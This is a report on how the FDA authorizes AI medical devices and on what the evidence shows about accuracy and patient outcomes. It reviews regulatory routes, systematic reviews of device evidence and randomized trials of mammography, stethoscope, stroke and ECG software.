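Under premarket approval, the FDA judges an individual product. A competitor with a similar device can't use the approval as a predicate and has to submit its own application. The approved device's maker needs the FDA's approval for later changes that affect safety or effectiveness.

An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 860.7, requires the applicant to provide "valid scientific evidence." Well-controlled studies are the main kind, but the regulation also accepts partially controlled studies, studies without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant experience with a device already on sale. It rejects isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions. So the FDA can approve a device without a randomized trial if it considers the other evidence strong enough.

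The same regulation defines effectiveness as providing "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the people the device is meant for. As in a 510(k), the evidence needed depends on the intended use. A manufacturer can hardly show that a heart valve works without following patients who have one. For software that only flags possible bleeding for a radiologist, the FDA can accept finding more bleeds as a clinically significant result.

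The FDA may also refer an application to an advisory panel of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and make a recommendation that the agency doesn't have to follow. The FDA can skip the panel if the application largely repeats information that a panel has already reviewed. A panel can question a study's design before the FDA decides, but it applies the same standard of evidence as the agency.

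### ImageChecker and the mammography programs that followed

R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000 marked suspicious areas on mammograms so that radiologists would take a second look. It was the first commercial system of its kind and included a neural network, according to SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*. At first it converted X-ray film into digital images and analyzed those. The FDA received the application on December 16, 1997 and approved it a little over six months later, on June 26, 1998 (FDA record, *M1000 IMAGECHECKER*).

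The advisory panel unanimously endorsed R2's ImageChecker CAD. At the meeting, FDA medical officer William Sacks estimated that the device could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists were then identifying, according to the Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. This would help patients only if radiologists acted on the right marks and earlier treatment improved the women's chances.

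Diagnostic Imaging reported that R2 tested an improved version of its device on data from the clinical trials behind the 1998 approval. Executives projected that for every 100,000 cancers found by mammography, the new version could help find another 14,200 early. They extrapolated this figure from detection results, so it doesn't show that any woman lived longer.

Other companies had to seek their own approvals for programs that did much the same job. Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* lists approvals for iCAD's Second Look in January 2002, Kodak's mammography software in November 2004 and Parascript's AccuDetect in August 2013. For another program, MammoReader, the date of the panel's recommendation is listed as "Not applicable", probably because the panel had already considered this type of software. The FDA's *ImageChecker® CT CAD Software System* page records that R2 also obtained approval in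 July 2004 for a program that helps radiologists review chest CT scans.

Premarket approval has remained rare for AI, partly because the FDA later moved programs like ImageChecker out of Class III.

### The move to Class II in 2020

The FDA began publicly considering this change in April 2015, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2018), and formally proposed it in June 2018. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) finalized it, effective February 21, 2020. The order covers software that marks possible breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on chest X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays.

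By then the old classification was hard to defend. Transpara, which helps radiologists both find and assess possible breast cancers, already had 510(k) clearance, while a program that only marked suspicious areas still needed premarket approval.

The FDA relied mainly on its experience with the devices. It had regulated them for nearly 20 years without seeing a need for post-approval studies. In the previous 10 years it had received no adverse event reports about them, and the only recall it had classified was of a device distributed without approval. RAPS quotes the FDA as saying in 2018 that the Class III programs had safety profiles "similar to the Class II CADe".

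The absence of adverse event reports is weak evidence that the software was accurate or useful, because failures such as false positives don't show up as adverse events. The FDA gave this reason itself when it denied Harrison.ai's petition in 2026. It had given the lack of reports much more weight in its 2020 decision, though that decision differed in keeping premarket review in place. The final order cites no study of whether patients did better with the software, but it adopts the findings of the 2018 proposal.

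Only two commenters responded to the proposal. One asked the FDA to require makers to collect data after sale when necessary, so that users could compare performance in practice with the premarket results. The commenter also asked for periodic retraining for clinicians and a quality assurance process for the software. The FDA declined all three requests, saying that the existing controls were sufficient and that it could still order surveillance of particular Class II devices under section 522 of the device law. Five years later, it required monitoring after sale for breast cancer risk software, so its approach may be changing, at least for new types of device.

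According to Mondaq, the order replaced premarket approval with 510(k) clearance for later makers. A company can now name an older program, such as ImageChecker, as its predicate, but it must also meet the special controls for CADe software. The change therefore did not remove the need for testing, and it may not have lowered the accuracy standard by much. It mainly let makers rely on comparison with a predicate instead of seeking a separate premarket approval for each product.

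In 2025, the FDA issued a similar order for software that both detects and helps diagnose abnormalities, a category it had created when it granted OsteoDetect's De Novo request. Carey, in *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*, mistook this order for the end of the 2018 proposal, which the FDA had already completed in 2020.

### Stronger evidence, but still mainly about accuracy

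Some of the De Novo files contain better evidence than a typical 510(k) for AI software. IDx-DR's maker tested it with real patients and inexperienced staff, and Clairity used tens of thousands of exams from hospitals that were new to its software. ContaCT's file was no stronger than those of many later triage programs. None of the four companies tested whether patients did better when doctors had the software, and the public record of ImageChecker's approval suggests that its evidence was about detection, not patient outcomes. These four are among about 40 De Novo grants for AI devices, so other files may include outcome trials.

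How much this matters depends on what doctors can do with a correct result. For ContaCT, the FDA could cite randomized trials showing that removing the clot helps patients, so an earlier alert could plausibly reduce disability. IDx-DR's benefit depends on patients seeing an eye doctor after a positive result. The benefit of Sepsis ImmunoScore is less certain, because doctors already suspect sepsis in every patient who gets a score. For Allix5, someone would have to show that changing a woman's screening because of her score improves health.

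An outcome trial would usually have to be much larger than these accuracy studies. In the ImmunoScore results, 33 of 698 patients (4.7%) died in hospital. If using the score lowered that rate to 3.7%, a trial would need about 6,300 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A trial that measured a more common outcome, such as admission to intensive care, could be smaller.

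A De Novo request is the FDA's best opportunity to ask for an outcome study. The agency could include one in the special controls for the new type of device, and every later maker of that type would then have to provide one too.

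## Do other reviews find the same gap, and is it wider for AI than for other devices?

Other reviews of the FDA's AI devices also find few prospective studies and almost no evidence about patients' health. Most of them use the FDA's public summaries of its decisions instead of a trial registry, so they don't have all the same limitations as the August 2026 study, which found three devices with an outcome trial. But they don't show that AI devices are unusual. Makers of most other devices don't run outcome trials before sale either, and the FDA approves many drugs on surrogate endpoints.

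### Six reviews and what they counted

The 2025 review in *JAMA Health Forum* covered 691 devices authorized up to July 2023. Its researchers found six devices whose summaries described a randomized trial and 53 with prospective data, including four that also had retrospective data. Three summaries reported patient outcomes. That matches the August 2026 figure partly by coincidence, because the earlier team counted any patient outcome, including vital signs, which Lunde and co-authors would usually have treated as surrogates.

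*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. It found a clinical performance study for 505 of them, a category that includes running software on archived scans. Only 53 of the studies were clearly prospective, and 12 of those were randomized. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues) reports that prospective validation was cited for fewer than one in five of 1,016 devices, but does not give the exact number.

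*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (Lee, Jay and colleagues, 2026) found that six of 70 orthopaedic devices (8.6%) had a "formal, prospective clinical trial", meaning that the maker enrolled patients to test the device. The trial did not have to assign patients at random or measure whether they recovered better. Another 48 devices had only retrospective tests on patient data, and 16 had no clinical testing. Of the devices with a reported sample size, half were tested on 208 people or fewer.

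Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Robustness includes whether software works on noisy images, and universality covers testing at more than one institution or on outside data. A device could satisfy all six principles without evidence that it helps patients.

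Wu and colleagues had already reported a shortage of prospective studies in 2021. In 2024, a team led by Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and Gail Henderson found that 226 of 521 authorizations (43%) lacked published clinical validation, according to a university news release, *Almost half of FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Daniels, 2024). The release's full headline wrongly describes these devices as "not trained on real patient data". The team studied how makers tested the devices, not what data they used for training.

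| Review | Devices covered | What counted as evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA Health Forum* review | 691, to July 2023 | Study design, timing and outcomes given in FDA summaries | 53 with prospective data, 6 with a randomized trial, 3 with patient outcomes |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | Any clinical performance study in the FDA's public documents | 505 with a study, of which 53 were prospective, including 12 randomized |
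| Loganathan and colleagues | 1,016 | Prospective validation cited in FDA summaries | Fewer than 20% |
| Lee and colleagues | 70 orthopedic, to February 2025 | Tests on enrolled patients or archived patient data, from FDA documents | 6 prospective, 48 retrospective, 16 with no clinical testing |
| Salih and colleagues | 1,105, from 2021 to 2025 | Evidence on six principles in FDA summaries | 391 with evidence on at least one principle, none on all six |
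| Chouffani El Fassi's team (Daniels) | 521 | Published clinical validation | 148 prospective, including 22 randomized, and 226 with none |

### Why the results differ

Suppose the maker of the program that looks for bleeding on head CT scans enrolls 500 patients at two hospitals, measures the program's sensitivity and publishes the result in a journal. The maker doesn't register the study, and the program's FDA summary mentions only "a clinical study". Windecker and colleagues would record a clinical study of unknown design. The *JAMA Health Forum* team would record no study design, although they might find the article in a separate journal search. Loganathan and colleagues would find no prospective validation in the summary, and Lunde and co-authors would find no registered trial. A team looking for published validation could count the same study as prospective.

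Differences like these may explain why Chouffani El Fassi's team counted 148 prospective validations in 521 authorizations (28%), while the *JAMA Health Forum* team later counted 53 in 691 (8%). The counts also depend on how each team defined prospective validation. Chouffani El Fassi's team included any validation in which the maker tested the device on real-time data from patients, so it may have counted studies that a stricter definition would exclude.

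The largest difference is in journal articles. The *JAMA Health Forum* team searched two databases for each device and found related peer-reviewed research for 272 of the 691 (39%). Lunde and co-authors reported peer-reviewed publications for only 12 of 1,357 devices, but they counted only devices they had already linked to a registered trial, so 12 is far too low as a count of all AI devices with published research. Most of that research is probably about accuracy, so it doesn't change the finding on patient outcomes much.

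Two reviews of the same kind of document can disagree. Windecker and colleagues and the *JAMA Health Forum* team both found 53 devices with prospective data, although one team's list was 212 devices longer. The team with the longer list also found twice as many randomized trials. Perhaps few of the newer devices had prospective studies, but the two teams may also have classified some of the same summaries differently.

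### Checking the denominators

Several published percentages leave out devices with no information, which makes the evidence look more common than it is. For example, the abstract of the *JAMA Health Forum* review gives the share of devices with randomized trials as 1.6%, which is six of the 368 devices whose summaries described a study design. Those six make up 0.9% of all 691 devices.

| Evidence | Published share | Share of all devices reviewed |
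|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial (*JAMA Health Forum*) | 1.6% of 368 | 0.9% of 691 |
| Randomized trial (Windecker and colleagues) | 2.4% of 505 | 1.3% of 903 |
| Robustness (Salih and colleagues) | 57.6% of 519 | 27.1% of 1,105 |
| Fairness (Salih and colleagues) | 25.0% of 519 | 11.8% of 1,105 |

The adjustment matters most for Salih and colleagues' result. They excluded 586 summaries for containing no relevant evidence, then reported that about a quarter of the remaining 519 had no evidence on any principle. If the excluded summaries are counted, 714 of 1,105 (65%) had none.

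But this team could also have missed evidence, because they first searched for words such as "robustness", "bias" and "reproducibility". That search could have missed a summary that described testing at six hospitals but used none of the search words, even though testing at several institutions counts as universality. The researchers did check summaries without any of these words, but they don't report how many they checked or how much evidence they found in them.

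According to the abstract of the orthopedic review, the share of devices without clinical testing fell from 62.2% in 2017–2019 to 19.7% in 2022–2024. In the body, the figure for the later period is 17.8%, and 19.7% is the share without clinical testing among devices that went through a conventional 510(k). The improvement is large with either figure, but the 2017–2019 figure is based on only about nine devices.

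### No study, or no report of one?

Windecker and colleagues separate missing evidence from undisclosed evidence better than the other reviews do. For 218 of the 903 devices (24%), the public documents stated that the maker had not done a clinical performance study. For another 180 (20%), the documents didn't state whether one had been done. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, kept these two groups separate when they studied recalls of the same devices. The orthopedic review has no "not stated" category, so some of the 16 devices it counts as having no clinical testing may have had tests that their summaries left out.

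There is a further gap among the 505 devices with a study. For 259 of them, the documents didn't give the design. The number of devices with a prospective study could therefore be anywhere from 53 to 492:

- At the low end, none of the 259 unspecified studies was prospective, and none of the 180 devices with no information had a prospective study. That gives 53 devices, or 6%.
- At the high end, all of those 439 devices had one. That gives 492 devices, or 54%.
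- If the 259 unspecified studies were prospective as often as the 246 with a stated design, the total would be about 109 devices, or 12%.

The true figure is probably nearer the low end, because a company that has paid for a prospective study has good reason to mention it. But the public documents are unclear for almost half of AI devices, so the high end remains possible, and it would be wrong to say that 94% had no prospective study.

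The same applies to participants' demographic information. Only 31 of the 691 summaries in the *JAMA Health Forum* study (4.5%) included any, although makers may have sent more of it to the FDA.

The maker, not the FDA, writes the usual 510(k) summary. Ren and colleagues found FDA documents explaining the agency's decision for only 46 of the 903 devices. A maker can also file a "510(k) statement" instead of a summary, promising to send the supporting information within 30 days to anyone who asks in writing.

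These weaknesses are older than most AI devices. The Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011) reports that the FDA had acknowledged summaries often lacked critical details. Device makers generally agreed, since they used the summaries to find predicates. They suggested abolishing the 510(k) statement and standardizing the summary. But when the FDA proposed publishing more about each device, companies worried about exposing proprietary information.

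Summaries have improved in some ways. The *JAMA Health Forum* team compared devices cleared before 2021 with later ones and found that the share reporting when the data were collected rose from 39% to 52%, and the share reporting a check for demographic bias rose from 2.5% to 19%. Salih and colleagues found evidence on fairness in 13% of their included summaries in 2021 and 34% in 2025.

Study designs show less sign of improvement. The *JAMA Health Forum* study found no change in the balance between prospective and retrospective studies. Orthopedics may be an exception, since the FDA cleared four of the six prospectively tested orthopedic devices in 2024, but these numbers are very small.

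The *JAMA Health Forum* review also reports that the number of devices with "clinical" outcomes rose from 5 to 28, but it is unclear what those outcomes were. It counts only three devices with patient outcomes and five with efficiency measures, such as time to treatment. The other 25 of these 33 devices may have reported costs, the only other kind of clinical measure the team looked for, or one of the figures may be wrong.

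### How other devices compare

Lunde and co-authors list the lack of a comparison group of devices without AI as a limitation, yet they write that drugs and implantable devices cannot be adopted "without proof of clinical impact". Implants can be adopted without such proof, because neither the 510(k) nor the De Novo route always requires clinical evidence. Everhart, Foroughi and colleagues (2026), in *Two decades of growth and trends in the FDA authorization*, found 14,001 implants among the 47,712 devices they studied, which came to market through these routes in eight large specialties from 2005 to 2024.

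As a rough guide to ordinary 510(k)s, the FDA reported in 2014 that one of its offices, which did not handle radiology, asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of cases. Windecker and colleagues found that 56% of the AI devices they reviewed had a clinical performance study. On these figures, AI devices look much better tested than other devices.

That comparison is too generous to AI. The 56% includes tests on archived scans, an option that the manufacturer of a new catheter doesn't have. If only clearly prospective studies count, the AI figure falls to between 6% and 8%, close to the FDA's figure for other devices. The FDA figure also leaves out clinical data that makers supplied without being asked. Based on these numbers, AI devices don't appear to be much worse than ordinary ones, but we can't conclude that the two are equal.

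Ordinary devices often need less new evidence because they differ less from their predicates. According to the Institute of Medicine, only about 15% of Class II and Class III 510(k) submissions in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 had new technological characteristics.

A text search of 510(k) summaries for all kinds of devices is less informative. A lawyer at Epstein Becker Green found performance statistics in only about 570 summaries from 2001 to May 2023. In the much smaller group of 691 AI devices, 166 summaries reported sensitivity. The difference is weak evidence that AI makers are more open, because sensitivity has no meaning for devices such as bone screws and surgical gloves. The lawyer also warned readers to treat the results with great caution.

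AI devices also go through De Novo more often than other devices. The route accounts for 0.4% of the devices that Everhart and colleagues studied, compared with 2.6% of AI devices. Timing may explain part of the difference, because De Novo grants have become more common and most AI devices are recent. De Novo doesn't guarantee strong evidence for other devices either. Among therapeutic De Novo devices, 43% reached the market either without a pivotal clinical study (the main study meant to support authorization) or with one that missed its primary effectiveness endpoint.

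Premarket approval requires clinical evidence, though not always from a randomized trial. Few devices of any kind go through it. Everhart and colleagues report that 510(k) and De Novo together account for more than 99% of devices authorized. An older government count, for 2003 to 2007, implies that roughly one device had premarket approval for every 31 that came through a 510(k). Among AI devices, the ratio is one to 81. AI devices are less likely than others to need premarket approval by the older count, but premarket approval is rare by either count.

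### Drugs face a higher standard, but often on surrogates

The law requires drug makers to provide "substantial evidence" of efficacy from adequate and well-controlled trials. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* notes that the FDA has broad discretion over how much evidence is enough, and that its standards have loosened over time. Even so, a company can't get a drug approved just by showing that it resembles an older drug that was never properly tested.

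But drug trials often don't measure how long patients live or how well they feel. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites a study of cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2008 to 2012. Of those approvals, 67% relied on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor shrinkage. For 86% of the approvals based on a surrogate, the drug had either failed to extend survival or had an unknown effect on it after a median of about four and a half years on the market.

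Accelerated approval, a route for serious conditions, lets the FDA accept a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but the company must do further studies to confirm the benefit. The FDA also accepts surrogates for regular approvals, which don't carry the same duty. Of 194 cancer drug authorizations based on surrogates from 1992 to 2019, 89 (46%) were accelerated and the rest were regular, according to *Informed decision‐making*.

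Cancer is not typical of all medicine. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* reports that, across all diseases, nine of 55 novel drugs approved in 2023 (16%) went through accelerated approval. The share that relied on surrogates could be higher, because regular approvals can use them too. In *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (2022), Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, who all work at the FDA, count more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group for which the agency uses surrogates in drug approvals.

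A drug surrogate is stronger evidence than an accuracy score, though. If a tumor shrinks after a patient takes a drug, the drug has probably changed something in the patient's body, whereas the CT program can correctly flag a bleed on an archived scan without affecting the patient at all. The FDA also publishes a table of the surrogates it accepts for drugs, but no special control for the radiology software described earlier requires makers to show that better accuracy predicts better health.

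### Is the gap specific to AI?

The shortage of outcome trials comes mostly from how the United States regulates devices in general. AI makers use the same 510(k) route as most other device makers, and the FDA faces the same limits on what it can ask of them. AI devices probably have more published accuracy data than most other devices, partly because archived scans make such data cheap to produce.

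None of these reviews ran the same search on AI and non-AI devices, so the gap could still be moderately wider or narrower for AI devices. Because most AI devices are in radiology, a fair review would compare them with scanners and ordinary imaging software rather than with heart valves.

AI does differ from physical devices in how well its test results carry over to other hospitals. A knee implant has the same shape wherever a surgeon uses it, although the surgeon's skill varies. The CT program may miss more bleeds when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients. Windecker and colleagues warn that both kinds of change can occur even at a hospital that supplied the training data. A hospital can therefore learn less from premarket evidence for AI software than from the same amount of evidence for many physical devices. This is a strong argument for testing AI at more sites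 and checking it again after sale. It doesn't by itself justify requiring outcome trials for AI software that flags scans while exempting an implant that stays in a patient's body for decades.

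## Does a more accurate AI device make patients healthier?

A more accurate AI device sometimes makes patients healthier, but accuracy alone rarely shows whether it will. Randomized trials have shown that AI can help doctors find more disease or start treatment sooner. Far fewer trials were designed to measure whether patients lived longer or stayed healthier, and their results are mixed.

### The steps between a correct output and better health

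When the program that looks for bleeding on head CT scans correctly flags a scan, the patient benefits only if a clinician sees the alert in time, believes it, and makes a helpful change to the patient's care because of it.

Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The Efficacy of Diagnostic Imaging*, sorted the evidence about a diagnostic test into six levels, which researchers still use. For the CT program, they would be:

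1. **Technical efficacy:** the scanner and software produce a usable result.
2. **Diagnostic accuracy:** the program's flags match the reference standard.
3. **Diagnostic thinking:** doctors change their diagnosis, or become more certain of it.
4. **Therapeutic efficacy:** doctors change the treatment, for instance by operating sooner.
5. **Patient outcomes:** more patients survive or keep the use of an arm.
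6. **Societal efficacy:** the benefit to society justifies the cost.

Success at one level is usually necessary for success at the next, but doesn't guarantee it. The standalone tests in most 510(k) files provide evidence at level 2, and reader studies come closer to level 3. Only a study that follows patients can provide evidence at level 5.

The benefit usually shrinks at each step. In the earlier example, the program flagged 45 of 50 bleeds. Suppose doctors were already treating 30 of those 45 patients as emergencies. For the other 15, staff see the alert early enough in 12 cases and act on it in 10. Faster treatment is possible for four of these patients and prevents disability in one. If the program flagged 48 bleeds and the other proportions stayed the same, it would prevent disability in about 1.07 patients. If staff instead saw every alert in time, the figure would rise to 1.25 without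 any gain in accuracy.

### Two generations of mammography software

ImageChecker and similar programs, which mark suspicious areas on mammograms, spread widely in the United States before researchers knew whether they helped in ordinary practice. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 43 US facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which adopted the software during that time.

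At those seven facilities, sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. The biopsy rate rose by about 20%, but radiologists found only about 1% more cancers (4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, up from 4.15). ImageChecker's maker had projected a 14% increase for an improved version.

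The software was routine by the time of a larger study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015). The study compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 that they read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was about 91.5% either way. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both groups. Among radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was lower with it.

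Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between facilities may have affected the results. But together they cover more than a million mammograms and show no overall gain in accuracy. One plausible explanation is that radiologists came to ignore the marks, or trusted unmarked areas too much.

Newer mammography AI has done better in a randomized trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, which enrolled 105,934 Swedish women in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each exam, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, AI assigned each exam to one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, using AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased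 the number of cancers they found by 29%.

The trial's primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening exam and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, was just inside that limit. MASAI therefore showed that AI could greatly reduce reading without making screening much worse, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

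Some reports went further. Lund University promised "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, and Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, highlighted a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers. That figure is based on 75 cases versus 89, and Gommers and colleagues present it only as a description of the data.

Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. Combining these percentages with the interval cancer rates gives a rough count of the cancers in each group:

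| | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 | 76 more |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 | 11 fewer |

Each extra cancer that would otherwise have come to light before the next screening should have reduced interval cancers by one. Even at the favorable end of the confidence interval, interval cancers fell by only about 33, so many of the 76 extra cancers would have appeared later or never caused harm. Early detection can save a woman's life if the cancer is dangerous, but it leads to unnecessary treatment if the cancer is harmless. MASAI's results so far don't show how many of the 76 were of each kind, and its primary endpoint was not death from breast cancer.

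The reduction in workload may not apply in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Such a clinic has no second reading to drop, so any benefit would have to come from better detection.

### When clinicians don't use the device

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) tested a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of the heart's sounds and electrical activity. The device's three algorithms check for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. The researchers randomly assigned 205 UK primary care practices, giving 96 the stethoscopes and training while the other 109 carried on as usual.

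After 12 months, practices with the stethoscopes had recorded new diagnoses of heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the other practices (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The trial therefore found no benefit, and an increase of more than about 2% is unlikely.

British newspapers and broadcasters had already reported a success. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, traces their stories to a conference talk in August 2025 about a different analysis of the same trial. That analysis compared patients examined with the stethoscope to similar patients from the control practices. The examined patients were 2.3 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure and 3.5 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation.

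The second analysis is much weaker evidence because it doesn't compare randomly assigned groups. Under the trial's published protocol, clinicians used the stethoscope at their own discretion, and they presumably chose patients whose hearts already worried them. The researchers tried to match these patients with comparable controls, but as StatsChat points out, they could link records for only about half of the examined patients, and the result depends on how good the matches were.

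The stethoscope may work well and still have had little effect on total diagnoses, because clinicians rarely used it. The 96 practices had 701,933 patients and recorded 12,725 examinations with the device, or fewer than two for every 100 patients. If examined patients otherwise had an average chance of a heart failure diagnosis, more than doubling that chance would have raised the total number of these diagnoses at the practices by only about 2%. Use also fell over time, and clinicians said this was because the device was difficult to fit into their work. Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* says that the technology worked well but did not significantly increase heart failure diagnoses overall.

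An earlier English trial, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, had a similar result. Hill and colleagues used software to identify people at high risk of atrial fibrillation and offered them a test. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related condition in 5.63% of the high-risk people in the software group and 4.93% in the control group, which was not a significant difference. Among those who took the test, the figure was 9.41%. People who didn't take the test couldn't benefit from it, but those who did may also have been more likely to have the disease.

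### When care changes but health may not

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) evaluates Viz.ai's stroke software, which the FDA first authorized as ContaCT. Four Houston-area hospitals switched on the software's alerts one after another, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. The researchers compared 140 patients from before the change with 103 from after it, all of whom had a procedure to remove a clot from a large artery in the brain.

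After adjusting for age, sex and stroke severity, the researchers found that doctors started the procedure 11.2 minutes sooner after the patient's arrival when they had the software. Viz.ai's premarket study had found that its alerts would have gone out an average of 51 minutes before the usual notification. The two figures measure different things, but the gap shows how much of a time saving can be lost before treatment begins. By the estimate the FDA cited, starting 11.2 minutes sooner would add about 47 days of healthy life per patient.

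The trial was too small to confirm such a benefit. After 90 days, 42% of patients in the software group could live independently, compared with 32% in the earlier group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than 11 minutes could plausibly explain. The researchers could not explain the drop either, but noted that fewer patients in the software group had a blockage in the internal carotid artery, which tends to be deadlier.

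The software also came with a messaging app for the whole stroke team, so better communication may have sped up treatment as much as the AI did. Staff may also have worked faster because colleagues could see how they were doing. The trial included only patients who had the procedure, so it couldn't show what happened to people whose blockages the software missed. *Effect Of Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection On Endovascular Therapy Treatment Rate* (Sheth, 2023) found that the software did not significantly change how many patients with a blocked artery had the procedure. Its main effect was apparently to speed up treatment that patients would have received anyway.

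A more accurate diagnosis can also leave short-term health unchanged. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a Taiwanese trial of software that looks for signs of a weakly pumping heart on an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors who received its results diagnosed the condition at 1.5 times the usual rate. They ordered no more heart ultrasounds than the control group, so they were probably better at choosing whom to scan. But their patients died at essentially the same rate, 4.3% compared with 4.5% in the control group. The researchers followed deaths for only 30 days, and drugs for a weak heart may take longer than that to prevent many deaths.

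### A trial in which fewer patients died

Another Taiwanese trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used ECGs to predict death rather than diagnose a particular disease. It enrolled 15,965 hospital patients. In one group, the software warned the doctor if a patient's risk score was higher than 95% of those in an earlier reference population. In the control group, doctors got no warnings.

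Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99. A benefit is likely, but it could be very small. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs. Those in the warning group also received more intensive care than those in the control group. This is what we would expect if the warnings led doctors to act.

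The researchers don't know exactly how the warnings prevented deaths. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the warning group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the control group. The difference is large, but only roughly a tenth of patients were high-risk, so it is probably based on about two deaths in the warning group and 19 in the control group. Several of the researchers may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the software. Another team should repeat the trial, ideally in a different country, before hospitals elsewhere count on the same benefit.

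Even so, this is the kind of evidence that accuracy studies can't provide. Sepsis ImmunoScore's maker showed that its software could separate patients who were likely to die from those who weren't. Lin and colleagues tested whether telling doctors about the risk changed how many patients died.

### Would the August 2026 study have counted these trials?

These four trials are a useful check on the PLOS study by Lunde and co-authors.

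| Trial | FDA status of what the researchers tested | Primary endpoint | Counted as an outcome trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI (Gommers and colleagues) | The FDA has cleared Transpara, but the clearance of version 1.7.0 is unconfirmed | Interval cancers | Almost certainly not |
| Stroke alerts (Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues) | Authorized | Time from arrival to treatment | No |
| TRICORDER (Kelshiker and colleagues) | Three algorithms with "regulatory approval", regulator not named | New diagnoses of heart failure | Almost certainly not |
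| ECG warnings (Lin and colleagues) | No FDA authorization mentioned in the paper's disclosures | Death within 90 days | Almost certainly not |

The PLOS team sorted its 34 trials by location and recorded none that took place in a single country other than the United States. MASAI, TRICORDER and the ECG trial are therefore almost certainly not among the 34, unless one of them is the one trial whose location was unclear. The team looked for trial numbers on the FDA's pages, where the agency also has no reason to mention a later study by Swedish or British researchers.

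MASAI is the most important omission, because the AI it tested, Transpara, is on the US market. Its primary endpoint is debatable as a patient-centered outcome. An interval cancer is a serious illness, which fits the PLOS definition, but the rate of interval cancers also measures what screening missed. TRICORDER is similarly hard to classify. O'Hare's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics* identifies the trial's stethoscope as the Eko DUO, which was already on sale. One of the trial's two main endpoints compared heart failure diagnoses made through a hospital admission with those made in the community. The PLOS team counted admissions as patient-centered when they were a primary endpoint, so reviewers could reasonably disagree about this trial.

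The researchers registered the stroke trial and ran it in the United States with an authorized device. But it started almost three years after the FDA granted the De Novo request, so the original decision documents could not have mentioned it. If the team had found the trial through PubMed, they would still have classified it as a process study because of its primary endpoint, even though the researchers also recorded deaths and disability.

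Counting MASAI would raise the total from three to four, which would not change the study's conclusion.

### What reviews of randomized trials have found

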